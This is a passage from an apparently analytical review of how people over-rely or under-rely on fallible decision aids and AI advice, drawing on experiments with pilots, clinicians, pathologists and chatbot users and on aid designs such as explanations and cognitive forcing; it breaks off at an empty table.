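| | Cases | Aid right | Operator alone right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Unusual weather | 20 | 8 | 14 |

An operator who can recognise unusual weather should follow the aid in the 80 ordinary cases and ignore it in the 20 unusual ones, which would score 90. Anna follows it every time and scores 84. A rational person forced to follow every forecast would also score 84, so Anna loses all six points by relying on the aid too much.

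Ben follows the aid in 80 cases, the ideal number, but 68 are ordinary and 12 are unusual. If the aid is as accurate in the cases he picks as in others of the same kind, he also scores 84. He loses points only because he follows it in the wrong cases. Telling him to trust the aid less would make him do worse. If he followed it a tenth less often in both kinds of weather, his score would fall to 83.

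If nobody can recognise unusual weather in advance, following every forecast is the best policy, and Anna's score of 84 is the best possible. She still follows all 16 wrong forecasts, so her overreliance rate is 100%, but she has made no error of judgement and would need better information to score higher.

The benchmark, the ideal level of reliance, is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. An experimenter can set how often the aid is right in each kind of case and decide what participants will know. But a dam authority that has seen only two major floods does not know how accurate its aid is in floods, so it cannot calculate how much to rely on it.

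### Counting the same evidence twice

An aid can mislead people by agreeing with them. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a report from MIT's news office, gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as proof that a wrong diagnosis is right. If the same misleading feature of the image fooled both, their agreement is not evidence that the diagnosis is right. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence and therefore tend to share errors.

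Counting the same evidence twice can also reverse a correct judgement. An operator initially thinks a flood is as likely as not. A high reading upstream then favours a flood by 4 to 1, and dry soil favours no flood by 6 to 1. Together they give odds of 4 to 6, or a 40% chance of a flood. The aid has only the upstream reading, so it reports odds of 4 to 1. If the operator treats this report as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 again, they become 16 to 6, a 73% chance, and the operator now expects a flood even though the aid has added no information.

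*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna et al., 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu et al., 2026), the same six researchers extended the model to people who trust the AI too much or too little. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone might be right 76% of the time alone, ignore an overlap of 90% and give the AI's evidence full weight. By the researchers' formulas, that person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone only if the AI's own accuracy is between 73.6% and 76.8%. A weaker AI makes the person less accurate, and a stronger AI is more accurate alone than with the person. If the overlap is only 50%, even a weak AI does not make the person less accurate, and the two together are more accurate than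 either alone until the AI's accuracy reaches about 82%.

In this example, even the most damaging AI, which is right about 65% of the time, lowers the person's accuracy only from 76.0% to 75.1%. Double-counting does much more damage in the model only if the person also overrates the AI. People who underrate it are partly protected, because they give less weight to the evidence they count twice.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the smaller model Llama-3.1-8b. In the 2,199 pairs of answers that Kong and colleagues analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. But participants gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Those with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for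 GPT-4o alone, so they would have done better to follow it more often.

The data also ruled out that participants ignored the overlap completely, but could not show how much of it they took into account. This was a weak test of the theory because there was little overlap to count twice, an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Like other two-step experiments, ChatBench may also understate overreliance. Double-counting therefore remains a possible cause of overreliance, but the main problem in this experiment was underreliance.

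### When colleagues stop checking

The theories so far concern one person using one aid, but people at work also see how their colleagues use it. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who repeatedly chose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They got accurate information about the AI when they verified an answer, but a vaguer and more favourable impression when they accepted one unchecked.

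When users in Biswas's simulation learned from one another's results, their opinions of the AI became more alike, but average overreliance stayed the same. Overreliance rose when Biswas made using the AI's answers without checking them more attractive to users whose neighbours had just done so. With hard tasks and a poor AI, users went from choosing to verify 29% of the time to 0.2% as this effect grew stronger. Biswas measured overreliance as unchecked use weighted by how wrong the answers were, and it rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

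In a simplified version of the mathematics, checking can collapse suddenly, but in the full simulation, where users differed from one another, it declined smoothly. Biswas points out that a gradual decline would be harder to notice in a real workplace.

Biswas's simulation, which was not fitted to data, shows that imitation could produce collective overreliance, but it does so because Biswas built imitation into users' choices. The comparison of remedies also depends on the simulation's settings. Making verification visible restored it almost completely, whereas making it easier raised it only from 4% to 12%. But Biswas gave visible verification more than three times as much influence on users as visible unchecked use, so its greater effect is unsurprising.

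### Why nonlinear systems may make checking harder

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but to check a forecast that an epidemic will peak in nine weeks, a user must work out the course of the epidemic, which is what the aid was meant to do. Partial checks can catch gross errors, such as a forecast that a reservoir will gain 10 million cubic metres when 5 million flow in and 3 million flow out, but they miss plausible errors. The experiments on simulated systems are only indirect evidence that advice about such systems is hard to check, because they tested how well people control the systems and not how well they judge advice about them.

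Users could still learn when to doubt an aid by comparing its forecasts with what happened, if outcomes came quickly and chance played little part. Suppose an aid keeps giving a 70% chance of flooding when the true chance is 50%. Users would need to see the outcomes of about 40 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, while keeping the risk of faulting an accurate aid to 5%. With one serious warning a year, that would take a town about 40 years. Brehmer's fire-fighting experiments showed that late reports lead to worse decisions, but his participants had no aid to rely on.

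An aid's failures may also cluster in unfamiliar conditions, so checking it in ordinary weeks may not show a user how it performs in floods. Zhang and colleagues found that three learned weather models did worst on record-breaking weather. The user's own judgement may fail in the same conditions, because an operator and a model that have both learned from the same ordinary decades are likely to share blind spots. Kong and colleagues' formulas assume this overlap is fixed, so they do not cover cases where it grows in a crisis.

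Automation can also hide an approaching threshold. Bainbridge warned that a controller may compensate for a developing fault until the fault is beyond control. At a dam, for example, an automatic gate might open a little further every hour to keep the reservoir level steady. The operator sees a constant level until the gate is fully open, and then the water rises quickly.

People have poor intuition about complex nonlinear systems. Experiments have repeatedly shown that they misjudge accumulation and exponential growth. Someone who expects an outbreak to grow linearly will find a correct forecast of rapid growth implausible and an incorrect forecast of slow growth reasonable. If an aid is 95% accurate and this person corrects only a tenth of its errors but overturns a tenth of its right answers, checking lowers accuracy to 86%. Poor intuition therefore leads directly to underreliance. It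 leads to overreliance only if people notice how badly their corrections turn out and stop checking.

Advice may also remove the doubt that would prompt people to check. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports an experiment in which the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% when people had access to AI advice, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The drop in accuracy depends on how often the advice was wrong, so we can infer little from it about aids that are usually right. For complex nonlinear systems, the drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying, because "I don't know" is often the correct answer beyond the predictability horizon.

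There is evidence for several of these steps, but none of the studies compares how people rely on the same aid in linear and nonlinear versions of a task. Nonlinearity also may not be what matters most. The atmosphere is chaotic, but forecasters can check a one-day forecast the next day and learn from thousands of past ones. Few people would check a long sum by hand, even though it involves no feedback or chaos. If the argument is right, overreliance should be worst where the aid's output is hard to check and outcomes are slow to appear, as in planning for epidemics or rare floods, and milder in daily weather forecasting.

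## Experiments on people using fallible decision aids

To find out whether people follow bad advice, researchers give them an aid that makes mistakes and record what they do. The results vary widely. In one trial, pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis to match a wrong one from an AI system only 12 times in more than 5,000, while students in a flight simulator followed about two-thirds of a computer's false instructions. The experiments differed in their participants, their tasks and how often the aid was wrong, which ranged from about one case in ten to almost always. The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Comparing people who get wrong advice with people who get none measures the harm the advice does. Comparing them with people who get correct advice usually gives a larger difference, because it also includes the benefit of correct advice.

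### A flight simulator with an unreliable monitor

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people doing the same simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map could not.

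There were 100 events over eight flights. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6, and gave wrong instructions on another 6. The table shows the average number of events that students in each group got right. The unaided group's figure for the events with wrong instructions is calculated from its total.

| What the aid did | Events | Right with the aid | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
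| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

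Over all 100 events, the aided students in the 1999 paper got five more right than the unaided students. The paper's abstract states that the unaided students did better, which is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aided students got about 6 fewer of those right, but about 11 more of the rest. Whether the aid is worth using depends on what the events are, because one missed engine fire matters more to a pilot than two prompt radio calls.

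The students guessed on average that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. But they were undergraduates earning course credit on a repetitive task, and may have been less careful than people with more at stake. In a second experiment with 144 students, about half made at least one omission error, and the average was 1.85 out of six. Alberdi et al. (2009) caution against calling every such miss overreliance. A person can miss what an alerting system has missed for several reasons, and the label encourages organisations to respond with training, which addresses only some of them.

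### Pilots, storms and ice

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they agreed that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The experiment apparently had no group without the aid, but the article also mentions a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

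Pilots can check other instruments to find out whether an engine is on fire, but they can't know for certain where a storm will go. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a planning computer. Ten pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel use and arrival time. Another ten could also ask it for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. For the remaining ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

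In one of the four cases, the computer proposed a poor route because it treated the forecast as certain. Pilots know that forecasts can be wrong. In an easier case, a pilot sketching his own route moved it further from a storm in case the storm drifted beyond its forecast position. But pilots who started from a computer-generated plan were more inclined to accept the poor route than those who had to work one out. With only ten pilots per version, the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers later ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes that experiment and examines, among other questions, when the computer's suggestions help a planner and when they do harm.

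Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested decision aids for pilots in 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for roughly opposite responses, and the wrong one may stall the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display showing what to do. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the information was correct, but worse when it was wrong. The harm was greatest with instructions and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

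Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The students had to keep the cabin's air within safe limits and repair faults. The aids ranged from a diagnosis of the fault to a largely automatic repair. When the aids worked, they improved performance, and the more automated ones reduced the workload further. But some students in every aided group accepted a wrong diagnosis, and those with the most automated aid also had trouble when they had to manage faults by hand again.

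The simulation recorded which readings the students opened before they acted, so the researchers could tell who had checked. Some of those who followed a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the relevant readings. Others had opened them all but missed the contradiction or discounted it, so anyone judging only by the number of checks would have considered them careful users. In a second experiment, a failure of the aid changed the students' behaviour more than a period of reliable service did.

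### Radiologists and physicians

In most of the recent experiments, experts judge separate images or written cases, usually in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The 11 least experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 80% of images with a correct suggestion and 20% of those with a wrong one. The 11 with moderate experience scored 81% and 25%, and the five most experienced scored 82% and 46%.

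Experience therefore made a large difference when the advice was bad but almost none when it was good. Even the most experienced group correctly rated fewer than half of the images that came with wrong advice. But the radiologists never rated the images unaided, so these falls of 36 to 60 percentage points do not measure the harm done by the wrong suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or from designs with limitations like this one.

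*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 Swedish doctors and medical students on 21 images of eardrums. The participants first chose between three diagnoses for each image without help, then saw the same images in a new order with suggestions from an invented AI system. The suggestions were right for 18 images and wrong for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the suggestions, but on the three images with wrong suggestions it fell from 41% to 25%.

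| Clinical experience | Three images, unaided | Same images, wrong advice | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

Hedman and colleagues conclude that less experienced participants were misled more often. The most experienced participants' accuracy fell the most in percentage points, but it had also started higher. They kept nearly two-thirds of their original accuracy, while the students kept about half. Experience seems to have helped mainly by making people more accurate initially, and it gave them only limited protection against bad advice.

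When participants had first been right and then saw a wrong suggestion, their final answer was wrong in 174 of 322 judgements (54%). When they had first been wrong and then saw a correct suggestion, they changed to the right answer in 784 of 1,530 judgements (51%). On these figures, they were no more likely to accept a good correction than to end up wrong after a bad one. The comparison is rough, because the published counts imply an accuracy of 78% on correctly advised images, whereas the paper reports 83%. Participants also changed their minds for reasons other than the AI's advice, since the second answer was wrong in 9% of the cases where they had been right and the AI agreed.

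A smaller experiment suggests a much larger difference between trainees and trained clinicians. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four case histories each, two of them with suggestions from a program that detects signs of autism. When the program was wrong, trainees got none of the cases right, while clinicians who had finished their training got 67% right. These figures come from only about ten decisions, because only about half of the participants saw a wrong suggestion, and they saw just one each.

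Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge about AI protects doctors from errors in its advice. All 44 physicians in their randomised trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They then diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the physicians given error-free advice. The training did not make the physicians immune to the errors, but it may have helped. The trial could not measure this because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without advice, so part of the gap may be due to correct advice raising the other group's scores on those three cases.

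### Seven per cent of pathologists' estimates

Planted errors may differ from those real systems make. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, avoided this problem by using a working AI system that was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the system's estimates on screen.

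A common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert whose first estimate was correct moved to the wrong side in line with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found similar rates of 6% to 11%.

The 7% is a share of all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong to begin with, so it understates how readily the experts gave way to wrong advice. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the user gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 4, which is 4% by Rosbach's measure but a third of the 12 cases in which it could have happened. But the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. An expert who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later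 without any advice, and no group repeated the task unaided.

The AI also led experts to correct 29 wrong estimates. By this yes-or-no measure, following it did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. A particular danger in any system with a threshold is that an aid can bring most estimates closer to the truth while pushing some to the wrong side of the threshold.

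The experts had only ten seconds to answer on half of the images. They reversed a correct judgement 19 times under this time pressure and 19 times without it. But after these reversals, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases.

### Chatbots and the loss of "I don't know"

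Members of the public also follow chatbots readily. In an experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026), reported in AI Productivity's *UPenn Study*, 359 people answered reasoning and knowledge questions and could consult ChatGPT. Participants followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. The 13-point difference suggests that they had some ability to tell good answers from bad, but not much. Some participants would probably have made the same mistakes without ChatGPT, so the 79.8% is not the rate at which it misled people.

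Chatbots can also lead people to choose a clearly worse option. In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less.

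Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people answer at all, whereas the other experiments in this section record which answer they give. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI for advice, and in the last experiment the advice appeared without their asking. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

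In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table gives the average share of questions that participants declined and the share they answered correctly.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
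| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall from 44% to 3% that Constantin reports comes from experiment 1b alone and is the largest of the set. The fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% comes from pooling the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4. In every comparison, however, people with AI advice declined far fewer questions, whether or not they had asked for it.

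Participants with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. The advice must therefore have led them to answer some questions wrongly that they would otherwise have got right, as well as to answer questions they would have skipped. Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Its unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

Unpaid participants may have copied the AI's answer because there was no penalty for guessing and they thought the researchers wanted an answer. Payment, which tests this explanation, had some effect. Paid participants asked for advice less often and got more answers right when they had the AI. But they still declined few questions and lost money as a result. In experiment 3, where a reminder of the payments accompanied each question, the averages imply that people with the AI lost about 36 cents over six questions, while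 people without it lost about 3 cents. Answering "I don't know" all six times would have lost them nothing. Larger stakes might have changed this, since 10 cents is a weak incentive to think hard about a question.

### Susceptibility and everyday harm

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI fails on so that they could see people's willingness to follow bad advice. If the advice had usually been right, following it would have been sensible, and this willingness would have been hard to detect. The results therefore measure susceptibility, which is how people respond when an aid is wrong, but not how much harm the aid does in everyday use, which also depends on how often it is wrong. The researchers state that they were not trying to estimate the accuracy of AI assistants. When they put the same questions to newer models, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often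 right on the others.

The ear-infection experiment can be used to separate the two. Correct advice raised accuracy by 16 points, from 67% to 83%, and wrong advice lowered it by 16. If the aid is right in a share $p$ of cases, correct advice gains $g$ points and wrong advice loses $l$, the average change in accuracy is

$$pg-(1-p)l.$$

This gives the 11-point gain that Hedman and colleagues found with an aid that was right for 18 of 21 images. If the aid had been right only half of the time, the gain would have been zero. If the doctors had seen only the three images with wrong advice, the result would have been a loss of 16 points. The same doctors with the same susceptibility could have produced any of these results, provided that they did not adjust to the aid's accuracy.

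*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes the lung-pathology trial mentioned at the start of this section, in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. In 477 of them, a pathologist who had been wrong unaided was right with the AI. In 12, or 0.2%, a pathologist who had been right unaided changed to match a wrong AI output, compared with 7% in Rosbach's 2026 study. The tasks differed, so we can't directly compare how susceptible the pathologists were. But the lung system was much more accurate, so pathologists saw wrong outputs that could mislead them less often.

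An average like this can also hide failures at the worst times, as the yearly scores of the learned weather models hid their failures on record-breaking days. Experiments with planted errors give an idea of what happens when the aid fails.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject aids that would help them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to make predictions from data, such as how well business students would do based on their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and how accurate they were. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

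Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people who had not seen an algorithm make mistakes gave more weight to its advice than to advice from other people. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but those who believed it came from an algorithm moved their guess 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from people. National security professionals, however, gave little weight to algorithmic advice when making forecasts, which made them less accurate than the lay participants.

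The two findings are compatible. People may start with a favourable view of algorithms and then judge them harshly after seeing them fail, as the students in the life-support experiment did. Most experiments on wrong advice are short and leave little time for this to happen. Their results may therefore overstate how far people would follow a bad aid after months of use, at least where its mistakes are easy to see.

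Even the people who preferred the algorithm may have used it too little. If the adviser and the user are about equally accurate and make independent errors, the best policy is to move halfway towards the advice, which is more than 45%. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers and used it less than they could have. Sánchez reviews a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

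The same people can rely on an aid too much and too little. Hedman's participants made on average about 2.3 errors on the three images where the AI's advice was wrong and 3.1 on the 18 where it was correct. They were far more likely to err on an image when the advice was wrong, but more than half of their errors came when it was correct. They would have scored 86% instead of 75% if they had always followed the AI.

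### Pooled evidence

The 6% to 11% range for correct judgements overturned comes from a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), the most direct summary of the effects of wrong advice in medicine. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so clinicians who would be wrong in 20% of cases unaided would be wrong in about 25% with wrong advice. The effect is much smaller than the drop in accuracy among Dratsch's radiologists, partly because the pooled estimate compares wrong advice with no advice. Both estimates predate language models.

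Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on the effects of automating more of a task. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also made people perform worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. The icing experiment fits this pattern, since wrong instructions did more harm than wrong information about the ice. The life-support experiment fits it only partly, because acceptance of wrong diagnoses did not depend on how much the aid automated.

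Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined whether people and AI together do better than either alone, using a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people did about 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI. Combinations also did worse on tasks that required a decision than on those that required people to create something.

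A loss of this kind doesn't show that people over-relied on the AI. The combination can also fall short because users overrule a more accurate aid too often, as Hedman's participants did. The meta-analysis therefore supports the view that people combine advice with their own judgement poorly, but it doesn't show whether they usually rely on the advice too much or too little. Its experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the AI systems were weaker than current ones. If people have not become better at deciding when to overrule an aid, rejecting good advice would become a larger part of the problem as systems become more accurate.

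In his review, Sánchez found that AI improved doctors' performance in bounded detection tasks, such as finding growths during a colonoscopy, but not in open-ended diagnosis, for which he had only one randomised trial. He selected the studies alone and by judgement, so the review is a better guide to what kinds of evidence exist than to how common each result is.

Few of these studies use dynamic tasks. None of the nine that Sánchez appraised in detail asked doctors to control a patient's changing condition with a faulty aid. Among the experiments described here, only those on icing and life support had people follow or reject advice about a system that then responded to their actions. None of the experiments gave people a faulty aid for managing a reservoir, a supply chain or an epidemic.

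A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion goes on to the next image without seeing any effect, whereas a reservoir operator who accepts a wrong recommendation will see the water level respond, perhaps several days later. This feedback could reduce the harm if the operator notices the mistake in time and reverses the decision. But the harm could also be greater, because the mistake changes the starting point for every later decision, and an operator who has forgotten the water already on its way may wrongly attribute the change in level to the river's natural flow.

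## Experiments on the design of decision aids

How readily people follow bad advice depends partly on how a decision aid presents it. Researchers have compared designs that explain the advice, delay it, criticise the user's own plan, or show how uncertain a forecast is. Several of these designs reduced overreliance, but with most of them people also worked more slowly, found the system more awkward or rejected more good advice. In some experiments, these drawbacks cancelled the benefit of reduced overreliance.

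### Explanations

An explanation should help a user catch wrong advice, because a bad reason may be easier to spot than a bad answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal and colleagues, tested this idea on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Those it helped saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the phrases in a review that most influenced the answer.

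On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or the logic questions either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. The logic questions show how this can happen, since a member of the research team had written a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. On the book reviews, explanations helped slightly even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes there without help.

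*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that an explanation helps if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier. Participants were asked which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. In 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In 50 by 50 mazes, which are tedious to solve by eye, it reduced overreliance.

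Written directions for the same route, which listed each step as left, right, up or down, did not help because they took so much effort to follow. In the clearest version, the route turned blue wherever it crossed a wall, which was against the rules. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

In the mazes, the highlighted route to a wrong exit always crossed a wall, so every explanation of a wrong answer visibly showed the error. Explanations of most forecasts don't have this property. For example, a flood forecast might come with the explanation that heavy rain and wet soil contributed most to it. Both facts can be true even if the forecast is far too high. A water balance would be more like the highlighted route, because an operator can check whether the predicted inflows and outflows add up to the predicted change in level.

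Explanations may also mislead people by making an aid seem more competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000, using AI advice that the researchers had set to be right only half of the time. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate. Participants who found the AI more transparent were more likely to switch to its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

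In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's perceived transparency had two opposing associations with giving up a right answer for a wrong one. The direct association was with fewer such mistakes (a coefficient of −0.26). But people who found the AI transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and these attitudes were associated with more mistakes (+0.43). Overall, greater perceived transparency was associated with more mistakes (+0.17).

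This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but could not assign how transparent people found the AI. Someone who likes computers may for that reason both rate the AI as transparent and follow its advice. The correlation between seeing explanations and being misled was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

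The effect of explanations may depend on whether a chatbot gives them and whether people decide in groups. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which explanations from a chatbot increased trust and overreliance but reduced people's understanding of what had influenced the advice. It also describes an experiment in which explanations helped groups avoid following wrong advice, although the groups took longer to decide and were no better at accepting correct advice.

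### Thinking before seeing the advice

An explanation does not help someone who does not read it, so some designs use cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs. Participants either gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

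The task was to look at a picture of a meal and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. It combines the three forcing designs because they did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
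| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong, which should have added nearly 5 points to the total, but the total rose by only 1. This implies that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right, because people had become warier of good advice as well as bad. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

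Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted the AI more also tended to follow more of its wrong answers, so a company that chose the design users trusted most might pick the more dangerous one. The experiment was short, with about a dozen questions per design. Someone who used the same system every day might learn to type anything as a first answer just to see the advice.

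How harmful a delay is depends on the job. Thirty seconds hardly matters to an operator deciding on tomorrow's water release from a reservoir, but it may be too long for an air traffic controller with two aircraft on converging paths.

### Rewards for independent work

Where checking is not worth a worker's effort, an employer can reward it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a short formula to show when such a reward is needed. Let $P_A$ be the AI's chance of being right and $P_H$ the person's. A right answer earns $\gamma$, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and solving the problem alone takes effort worth $\lambda$. Someone who wants the best return should accept the AI's answer whenever

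$$P_A \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

Suppose a worker earns 6 pence for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of answering alone at 0.6 pence. A worker who is right 80% of the time should accept advice from any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. If the AI is right 75% of the time, accepting its advice earns the worker 4.5 pence on average, while working alone is worth 4.2 pence after subtracting the effort. Accepting is better for the worker, but the employer gets wrong answers 25% of the time instead of 20%.

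An experiment with 180 people tested two remedies for overreliance. Participants had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted pictures. One group earned a fixed amount for each right answer. A second group earned less for a right answer but received a bonus if they had found it themselves. A third group could earn a larger bonus, but only on pictures where the AI had low confidence.

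| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
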